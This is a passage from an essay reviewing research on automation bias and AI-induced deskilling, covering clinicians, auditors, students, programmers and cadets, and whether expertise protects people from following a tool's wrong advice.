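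Being responsible for a decision can also encourage people to follow a tool they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software predicts behaviour well but preferred to use it, because it reduced the professional and personal risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count this as automation bias, since the judges aren't mistaken about the software and are responding to incentives, though the result for the defendant may be much the same.

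### Wrong advice in medicine and from generative AI

Studies of clinical decisions find similar errors. In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake, which fits the effort explanation. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong computer suggestions made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms.

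People can also trust machines too little. Studies of "algorithm aversion" find that some people abandon a tool after seeing it make a small mistake, even when it performs better than they do.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to a generative AI tool's errors. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

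Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. Errors reduced reliance, but not by much. The average bid fell by 6 cents between one error and five, while the value of a turn fell by 20 cents, from 45 to 25, for someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had just seen.

By this measure, people relied too little on the good tool and about the right amount on the bad one. This result isn't conclusive, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and could reasonably expect to do worse than the demonstration. But it suggests that people can rely on a tool too much or too little because they respond weakly to its record, even if they have no general fondness for machines.

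Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. AI systems often fail at things that people find simple, and a tool that does so seems harder to predict. The bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment measured whether people wanted to use the tool and didn't ask them to find its mistakes. Participants saw a summary of the tool's errors before bidding. In ordinary use, people miss many of a tool's errors, so their reliance on it probably responds even more weakly to those errors.

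### When the tool is the better judge

If a tool is right more often than the person using it, it is hard to see why following it should count as a bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak bias, people follow the tool without checking evidence they could easily have consulted, which is close to complacency and may amount to negligence. In strong bias, they follow the tool even though they have seen the contrary evidence.

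In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment in favour of a conflicting one from the AI. The change improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Time pressure didn't make bad changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

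Jovchevski and colleagues judge whether people trust a system too much by comparing their trust with what the system can do. They consider a person's confidence irrelevant. This is their answer to the objection that these experts weren't biased, since deferring to the AI was sensible if they were unsure of their own estimates and had good experiences with it.

They add the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contain too few people with this kind of income, but defers to the system because it has usually been right. If the decision turns out to be wrong, Jovchevski and colleagues would call it biased, no matter how unsure the officer was.

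The loan officer example is convincing because the officer knew of a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. The pathology example is less convincing because the experts deferred in all 67 cases, yet only the 38 that turned out badly count as bias. Whether a decision was reasonable should depend on what the person knew when making it. A split of 38 to 29 is also too close to even to show that the experts were wrong to defer in general.

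When a tool and its user disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the tool is right on 90 questions out of 100 and the user on 80. The tool must then be right in ten more of their disagreements than the user is, because both totals include the questions they both get right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 26 questions, of which the tool gets 18 right and the user 8. A user with no other information does best by following the tool every time, even though this means making ten errors.

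A user who can tell in which eight disagreements they would be right can reduce the errors to two. Deference becomes a bias when the person had a practical way to identify those cases and didn't use it. The loan officer had one, and so did the pilots with five other indicators of fire, but it is less clear that the pathologists did.

The 1999 experiment is also a hard case. A student who obeyed the aid on every event without checking a gauge would have scored 88 out of 100, which is higher than the average for students without the aid and almost exactly what students with the aid achieved. Following the aid was a bias in the sense that the infallible gauges were on the screen, but it was not a bad strategy for getting through the session.

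This counts every error as equally serious, but shutting down a working engine is surely far worse than being late with a radio call. If mistakes on the twelve events that the aid got wrong were more than about 1.8 times as serious as ordinary ones, the aid would have done more harm than good.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, especially when a system is much better than people at a task and they can't check its output, or would take unreasonably long to do so. They object to strong automation bias partly on moral grounds, arguing that it interferes with people's autonomy and with a duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. That duty is easiest to defend where human judgement improves the outcome, since a patient gains little from a doctor's autonomy if the doctor uses it to overrule a correct diagnosis.

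How much a user should defer to a tool therefore depends on how accurate the user is. If the tool is right 90% of the time, a person who is right 60% of the time cuts their errors from 40 in 100 to 10 by always following it. Someone who is right 95% of the time doubles their errors, from 5 to 10, by doing the same. Telling the first person to trust their own judgement more would add errors, at least until they learned to recognise when the tool is wrong.

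## The theory of technology dominance: how novices come to depend on a tool and experts lose skill

A person who is right 60% of the time does better by following a tool that is right 90% of the time, but years of following it may change the person's own accuracy. In 1998 two accounting researchers, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, published the theory of technology dominance, which describes what happens when unskilled people use an expert tool and what happens to everyone's skill afterwards. It is the closest formal precursor to the second premise of the weakest-operator argument, that less competent people catch fewer of a tool's errors.

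Arnold and Sutton were trying to explain why expert systems had failed commercially. These programs stored specialists' knowledge so that less experienced staff could use it. Large professional firms promoted them in the 1980s but had all but given up on them a decade later. The theory has eight propositions about who relies on such a system, how it affects their decisions, and how prolonged use affects their skill. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) kept the eight with small changes and added 19 narrower ones, mostly about why the effects occur. A journal version followed in 2023.

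### Who relies on the tool

Under the theory's loose definition, people rely on a system if they take its workings and output into account when forming their own decision, so someone can rely on it a little and still overrule it.

The theory predicts that, among people with little or moderate experience, the least experienced rely on the system most. It predicts that experienced people also rely on it when the task is hard, when they know the system well, and when it seems to reason as an expert would. Sutton and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Williams that supported all of these predictions using more than 100,000 credit-risk assessments.

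### When the tool knows more than its user

Proposition 5 matters most for the weakest-operator argument. It is the claim that when a system has more expertise than the person using it, users who know less are more likely to make a bad decision with the system's help.

Arnold and Sutton gave two reasons. The system depends on facts that the user collects and interprets, which a novice may do badly. The novice also lacks the knowledge to tell whether the system's answer is reasonable. Someone who leaves out an important symptom when consulting a chatbot, and then believes the diagnosis, has run into both problems.

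Bad inputs complicate the formula for uncaught errors, e × (1 − c), because they make e, the tool's error rate, depend on the operator. A novice may both get more wrong answers from the same tool and catch fewer of them.

Under Proposition 6, experts should make better decisions when they rely on a system whose knowledge roughly matches their own, much as they do when they talk a case over with a colleague. Arnold and Sutton called such a system an "electronic colleague" and assumed that the expert stays involved and keeps some control.

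Proposition 5 only compares less skilled users with more skilled ones, though it is easy to misread as a claim that tools make novices worse. Suppose a novice is right 60% of the time alone and 85% with a tool, while an expert goes from 90% to 97%. With the tool, the novice makes five times as many errors as the expert, as Proposition 5 predicts, but the tool has still cut the novice's errors from 40 in 100 to 15. To show that a tool harms novices, researchers have to compare novices who have it with novices who don't.

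The 2022 extension adds several reasons why novices might do badly. Operating the system takes attention away from the decision. A junior auditor can fill in every box on the screen without considering what the answers mean for the company, which makes errors of omission and commission more likely. Novices tend to learn the surface features of a case and miss the deeper pattern, so they don't recognise the same problem when it looks different. They also misjudge their own ability because they mistake what they can look up for what they know.

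Rigid software should make this worse. Sutton and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Seow, in which people looked for weaknesses in a company's internal controls (its safeguards against error and fraud). One system made them respond to every item on a fixed list. The other showed a similar list but let them write strengths and weaknesses freely. People using the first system were much more likely to miss weaknesses that weren't on its list.

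The evidence that users misjudge their own ability is more mixed. Dowling and Leech (2014) found that junior auditors at a large firm thought themselves better than their predecessors because the firm's software made the work so easy. More experienced auditors doubted that the juniors could manage without it. But the junior auditors in Stensjö (2020) readily admitted that they didn't really understand the automated tasks they were completing. Sutton and colleagues count both findings in the theory's favour, although Stensjö's auditors seem to have judged their own ability quite well. Sutton and colleagues also concede that much of their account of memory and overconfidence comes from research on internet search, and that researchers still need to test whether it applies to systems for professional work.

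### Bankruptcies and lies

Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision-makers' judgments*, tested the theory on insolvency, where accountants judge what to do about a failing business. An intelligent decision aid made novices' judgements more biased and made those of experts (partners, directors and managers) less biased.

This finding is stronger than Proposition 5, because here the tool itself seems to have done novices some harm. It also fits the weakest-operator argument, since the same software had opposite effects on people with different levels of skill. But bias is only one kind of error in judgement, and an aid can add bias while removing other errors. Arnold and Sutton were also testing their own theory.

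Jensen, Lowry and colleagues (2010), in *Technology dominance in complex decision making*, found only partial support for the theory. They asked students and law-enforcement professionals to use a computer aid to judge whether people in recorded interviews were lying about something serious. The students relied on the aid more, as the theory predicts. But both groups became more accurate with it, and the professionals gained no more than the students. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how they used it.

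Both groups also often discounted the aid's recommendations, and many of the professionals didn't open its explanation when it contradicted them. This doesn't look much like an exchange between colleagues, and it suggests an error of disuse, since the aid was helping.

One possible explanation is that law-enforcement work doesn't make people much better at spotting lies, in which case the "experts" had little expertise to contribute. The theory could still be right, but it would be harder to apply. Before predicting who will benefit, an employer would have to find out who is really an expert, and job titles and years of service might not show that.

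### What long use does to skill

Proposition 7 predicts that the longer people use an intelligent aid, the more their own ability at the task declines. This deskilling includes both experts whose skill fades and novices who never acquire it. Proposition 8 concerns whole professions, whose knowledge may stop growing if everyone learns from the same system. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that this is very hard to test and that designing new systems may itself advance a field.

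Sutton and colleagues expect that experts who can leave decisions to a system they trust will do so more and more often, and that long breaks from making those decisions themselves will leave them closer to novices. Bainbridge made much the same point about control-room operators in 1983. The 2022 extension of the theory gives the example of a corporate finance department that installed software to do certain tax work, then dropped the software a few years later. Staff who had once done the work could no longer do it competently. This is only one department, though, and the work itself may have changed in the meantime.

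In an early experiment on novices, McCall and colleagues (2008) taught one group of management accountants with a computer system that made information easy to find, while another group searched through printed materials. The computer group did better on projects while learning. Several weeks later, without any materials, it remembered less and performed worse than the print group.

Dowling and colleagues (2008) found that, among auditors with several years' experience, those whose firms used highly restrictive software were worse at identifying audit risks by hand than those whose firms used less restrictive software. But the auditors weren't randomly assigned to firms, so the firms may also have differed in whom they hired or how they trained them.

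### Three months of AI in the colonoscopy room

The best-known study of experts apparently losing skill to AI concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the system was randomly on or off depending on the date of the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations without AI in the three months before the system arrived with examinations without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

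Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Examinations were randomly assigned to use the AI or not, but the centres did not introduce it at a random time, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They examined 1,382 people in the later period, 74% more than before. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

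The examinations with the AI switched on also raise doubts. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, fewer than they had found without AI a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials suggest that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. So either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues think lost skill is more likely. They add that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already weakened the doctors' unaided performance, which served as the baseline.

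The drop in detection also varied a lot. It was 15.1 percentage points among the five female doctors and 2.9 among the 14 men. It was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, perhaps only because those centres had had an unusually good three months beforehand. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Even if the AI was the cause, it seems unlikely that doctors with decades of practice forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the AI. That would be complacency that persisted without the tool. It might be easier to correct than a real loss of skill, but until it was corrected, it would be just as bad for patients.

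A longer study by Okumura and colleagues, however, found no decline in doctors' performance without AI. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the study followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who had already been finding adenomas in at least 25% of patients got better, even when the AI was off. Those who had been finding them in fewer patients neither improved nor declined.

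Okumura's team included developers of the AI system, and the study covered only one centre. The editorial is wrong that the Polish result was worst among less experienced doctors, since all 19 doctors were veterans. Still, three years is a better test of Proposition 7 than three months, and the three-year result doesn't fit the proposition.

### Students who lose the chatbot

Much of the evidence on novices comes from students. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students in maths classes at a Turkish high school. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning, and a third had no AI.

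An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports gains during practice of 48% with GPT Base and 127% with GPT Tutor. But the students with GPT Base had relied on it too heavily, and when they had to work without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. Those who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss.

Anyone who judged these students by their practice work would have thought that GPT Base was helping them. An employer who sees only AI-assisted work could make the same mistake.

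The experiment took place in a single school and covered about 15% of the maths curriculum, so it can't show what years of use would do. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, so the difference between them came from how the researchers had set them up. The result is therefore evidence against one way of providing AI, and only indirect evidence that using AI makes people lose skill.

Other experiments have found gains. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam that paid for good results. Those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only a textbook. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to read on their own first, the opposite of what the Turkish result might suggest. But all the students studied for only 25 minutes,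 so those with the tutor had little time to become dependent on it.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a much larger study, with 7,200 students in 55 STEM classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses and adjusted them in response to students' comments. The students took exams without AI, such as supervised tests on paper, so their improvement can't simply be due to AI answering the questions for them.

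In October 2026, Liu, Sweet and colleagues published *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in the university's online learning system fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated drop in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

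The evidence that grades fell is uncertain. Across all courses in the trial, the estimated fall was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching or marking could have affected the result considerably. Final grades may also reflect coursework and attendance as well as what a student can do alone. If students took their questions to the tutor, they may have used the online system less without studying less.

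In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) still calls the trial important. Instructors' choices about AI depend on who they are and what they teach, so ordinary classroom experience is a poor guide to AI's effects. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the trial with another study by the same researcher, whose results suggested that a little maths practice with AI might help struggling middle-school pupils.

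These studies differ on the direction of the effect. How students used the tool is a likelier explanation than their age, since university students appear on both sides. The Turkish students got answers from GPT Base and skipped the work, while in Maryland the tutor may have displaced other learning activities without providing what students got from them.

### Programmers learning something new

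Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a setting close to real work. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

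According to Anthropic's summary, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can see that code is wrong and work out why.

Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

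Screen recordings show that the loss was very uneven. Twelve people had the AI write most of their code or do their debugging, and they averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on the pattern of use. Another 12 asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, and averaged between 65% and 86%, which is about as good as the group without AI, or better. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

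In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the blogger and software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when they hand it to an AI, but he objects to drawing further conclusions from the study. About half of the AI group spent time retyping the assistant's code by hand, which hid a speed-up of about 25% among the rest. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model at the time. And a programmer who learns 75% as much from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks.

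The last objection can be checked roughly. If quiz scores measure learning, the four people who delegated everything learned about 58% as much as the programmers without AI (39% against 67%), so they would have needed to do about 1.7 times as many tasks to catch up. They finished in 19.5 minutes, compared with about 25 for the group without AI, which left time for only about 1.3 times as many. A faster tool could make up the difference, but a better model would also make fewer mistakes for people to learn from, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do whole tasks on their own to reduce learning further.

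The limitations listed in the paper are probably more serious. The session took about an hour, whereas real skill takes months or years to develop. Participants received a flat fee, were told to work as fast as they could, and had no reason to care whether they would remember Trio afterwards. Someone who needed Trio for their job might have used the assistant differently.

Even so, the programmers without AI did better at every level of experience. A programmer who has worked for seven years is still a novice with each unfamiliar library, so some of a firm's best programmers may at times be among the weakest operators of a coding assistant.

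### A fixed group or a growing one?

Research suggests that using a tool can turn more people into weak operators, though the evidence is clearer for people who are still learning than for those who already have the skill. The size of the effect depends on how they use the tool. Because the group of weakest operators can grow, an employer who identifies them once and then trains them or gives them safer work may not have done enough.

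Easier access to AI may worsen dependence and loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help on request, then without it again. When help was easier to get, they asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse than the others once it was gone. People who found the puzzles hard were presumably more likely to ask, so some of that difference probably existed from the start.

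Weaker users may also fall further behind. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records looked more typical of the AI era improved more slowly. Users linked to teams for two elite programming competitions showed no such pattern. Similarly, Okumura found that only the better doctors learned from the AI.

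However, the elite programmers may be no less susceptible. People who let AI replace their practice are unlikely to qualify for a competition that bans it, so they would drop out of the elite group before anyone measured them. Most workplaces don't screen people out in this way.

Nobody knows how much skill is being lost overall, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) attributes to a gap in the data. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only what they produce with the skills they already have, so a firm could look productive for years while its juniors learned nothing.

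These studies also mostly measure how well people work alone, while the weakest-operator argument is about how well they catch a tool's mistakes. People can lose the first skill and keep the second. For example, someone who can no longer do long division may still notice when a calculator gives an absurd answer. The two skills are more closely linked in colonoscopy, because a doctor who overlooks more adenomas without the AI will probably also overlook more of those the AI misses. For programmers, the closest measure of how well they catch mistakes is the debugging part of Shen and Tamkin's quiz, where people who had used AI were furthest behind those who hadn't.

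## Novices and experts compared: does skill protect against over-reliance?

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both naive and expert participants showed complacency and automation bias. This leaves open whether the two groups were equally prone to them. A reviewer who misses one in ten of a tool's mistakes and one who misses six in ten may both be relying on it too much, but it matters a great deal which of them checks the work.

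Premise 2 of the weakest-operator argument requires only that less competent people catch fewer errors, so mistakes by experts don't refute it. It would fail if experts missed about as many errors as everyone else.

Studies can measure how many of a tool's mistakes people let through, or how much worse people do with a faulty tool than with none, and the two measures can rank novices and experts differently. Suppose a tool overlooks 100 tumours. A novice would find 30 of them alone and 25 with the tool, while an expert would find 80 alone and 60 with it. Using the tool makes the expert miss 20 more tumours and the novice 5 more, yet the expert still finds more than twice as many as the novice. Premise 2 concerns only how many tumours each finds with the tool.

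### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Singh and colleagues (1998) compared pilots with about 440 hours of flying experience to non-pilots. The pilots became complacent too, but they detected more of the automation's failures. So one of the studies behind the 2010 conclusion about experts also found that experience helped. However, these pilots had far fewer than the 1,500 hours an airline pilot in the United States normally needs, so the study can't show how much more protection a long career would give.

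Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with and without an aid that detected conflicts, meaning aircraft that were going to pass too close to each other. When the aid failed to point out a conflict, the controllers were more likely to miss it than when they worked without the aid. Lack of skill is not a good explanation, because controllers detect conflicts as part of their job.

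But Metzger and Parasuraman didn't compare the controllers with novices, and neither did Mosier and colleagues, whose professional pilots shut down a healthy engine. Testing only experts can show that skill doesn't protect people completely. To find out how much it protects them, researchers have to give the same task to people with different levels of skill.

### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

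Dratsch and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). According to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they took to be an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Some of the system's suggestions were right and others were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

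| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy, so a hospital could hardly have told them apart while the tool was working well. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

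The moderately experienced group did only slightly better than the inexperienced one, which might mean that protection takes a long time to develop. But the study divided 27 people into three groups, so the size of the differences between groups is uncertain. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced readers in particular and, in RSNA's account of the study, describes the effect on highly experienced radiologists as surprising.

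The table compares ratings made with right advice to ratings made with wrong advice, but not to ratings made without advice. Some of these mammograms might have misled inexperienced readers even without advice, so the table can't show how much of the gap arises because they rely on the tool more and how much because they are worse at reading mammograms. This hardly matters for premise 2, because the patient gets the wrong rating either way. It matters more to someone designing training, who would need to know whether to teach people about using the tool or about reading mammograms.

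The study also examines how radiologists respond to advice, and its error rates don't measure the accuracy of current AI systems. A better system would make fewer wrong suggestions, but a radiologist who saw them less often might be no better at catching them.

### Pathologists and years of experience

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for similar differences among people trained in the same field. They returned to the tumour-cell experiment, in which 28 pathology experts made estimates unaided and then, two weeks later, with AI. The experts abandoned 38 correct estimates for wrong ones from the AI, which is about 7% of all the AI-assisted estimates. An earlier review by Goddard and colleagues had found rates of 6% to 11% in other areas of medicine.

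The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. So the experts must have deferred to the AI in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. But some of them might have changed their answer even without the AI. Estimating tumour cells by eye is notoriously inconsistent, and nobody repeated the task unaided, so part of the 7% could be ordinary variation between attempts.

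To see who relied on the AI most, Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved from their first estimate. If I is the first estimate, A the AI's estimate and F the final one, the measure is:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

An expert who sticks to their first estimate scores 0, and one who switches to the AI's estimate scores 1. Someone who starts at 20%, sees the AI suggest 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5.

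Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues cite a similar finding by Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) that less experienced doctors were more likely to revise a diagnosis when it differed from a computer's.

However, people can rely on a tool less without relying on it well. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the samples, and an expert who ignored it throughout would have scored 0 but gotten none of its help. The formula also doesn't account for the direction in which people change their estimates. Someone who starts at 20%, sees the AI suggest 40% and moves to 10% still scores 0.25, even though they moved away from the suggestion.

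On average, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring and treat it as a bias, but they also note that giving half the weight to independent, well-meant advice is generally rational. Whether half was too much here depends on how the AI's accuracy compared with each expert's. The finding that experience reduced reliance therefore gives premise 2 some support, but less than the mammography results, which show how often each group was wrong.

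### Cadets and civilians

Skill and training are hard to separate in medicine, because doctors acquire both over the same years. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had also attended university. Neither group had long experience of the task. Participants had ten seconds or less to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

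In the easier rounds of Kahn and colleagues' study, where people could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Because half of the advice was right by design, these figures understate how often wrong advice misled people. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

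The cadets were also better at the task. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 77% correct, compared with 52% for the public. There were only two possible answers, so many members of the public did little better than chance, and deferring to the computer may have seemed sensible to them.

Yet once Kahn and colleagues had accounted for which group people belonged to, neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. Something about the cadets seems to have helped, but the study can't identify it. Kahn and colleagues suggest the cadets' military and AI training. Cadets may also take a question about enemy aircraft more seriously than a member of the public filling in a survey, and the academy selects its students, so they may have differed from the public before their training.

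Timing is another problem, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had seen chatbots make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the average person still knows little about AI, so a new public sample would probably give much the same result. That may be right about the public, but it doesn't show what cadets would have done in 2022.

Cadets also responded more than the public to what the researchers told them about their adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it couldn't help here because the advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others.

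Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice didn't make them more open to good advice. The 45% figure seems too high. Only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so people would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

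Trained people can reject a tool that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

### When the best readers lose the most

The strongest evidence that a tool can hurt experts more than others comes from breast screening. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without a program that marks suspicious areas. The original study had found no significant effect on average. But when the six best readers used the program, the share of 15 difficult cancers they detected fell by 14.5 percentage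 points. For the other 44 readers, detection of 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 points.

When the program misses a difficult cancer, only readers who would have found it alone can do worse by relying on the program. The best readers could therefore suffer the largest drop in detection and still find more of the difficult cancers than their colleagues, as in the invented example of the 100 tumours. This would be a problem for a clinic that gave the program to its best readers, but it wouldn't contradict premise 2.

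The result is also fragile. Six readers and 15 cancers make 90 readings in each condition, so a fall of 14.5 percentage points amounts to about 13 readings. Povyakalo and colleagues were exploring existing data, and they used the results to set the cutoffs between better and worse readers and between easy and difficult cancers.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) covers 140 radiologists who looked at chest X-rays and estimated the probability of 15 conditions, with and without AI predictions. The AI's effect varied a lot between radiologists. It cut the average error of the person it helped most by about 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, and raised the error of the person it hurt most by about 1.3 points. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

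Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools didn't predict this. When they combined all three, the radiologists expected to benefit more did not. Skill, measured as accuracy without AI, was also a poor predictor.

Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on a different set. If they had used the same cases for both, skill would have looked like a good predictor of the AI's effect because of regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to have a bad run without AI looks weak, then seems to improve with AI simply because the bad run ends, while one who starts with a good run seems to get worse. This makes any tool appear to help weak users and hurt strong ones.

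They also deliberately ran the analysis the wrong way, using the same cases to measure both unaided error and the AI's effect. Each extra point of unaided error then came with an apparent gain of about 0.36 points from the AI, a highly significant result. With separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. If Povyakalo and colleagues judged their readers' ability and the program's effect on the same mammograms, part of the best readers' loss could be due to good luck in their unaided readings that didn't repeat when they used the program.

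The AI helped radiologists less the further its predictions were from the truth, and wrong predictions worsened their performance overall.

This need not conflict with the mammography study, where experience clearly helped. Yu and colleagues measured the overall benefit of AI, which combines what doctors gain from its correct predictions with what they lose from its mistakes. A radiologist who ignored the AI would show no benefit and no over-reliance. An inexperienced one might gain a lot from correct advice but lose as much to wrong advice, and so also show no benefit on average despite relying on the AI too much.

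All 140 participants were radiologists. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, covers a wider range of readers, including trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists, and reports that the less experienced generally gained most from AI. Experience may predict whether a junior doctor will gain more from AI than a radiologist, but not which of two radiologists will gain more. If so, an employer choosing between two qualified people would learn little from their years of service.

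### Knowing the task, the tool and oneself

Researchers also mean different things by "expert". Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of data analysis and knowledge of AI. A doctor might know a lot about medicine but very little about AI. They found that studies disagreed on whether subject experts show automation bias, even when the studies used similar tools that offered one recommendation for the person to accept or reject. They want researchers to report each kind of expertise separately and to test more of the people who would use the tool.

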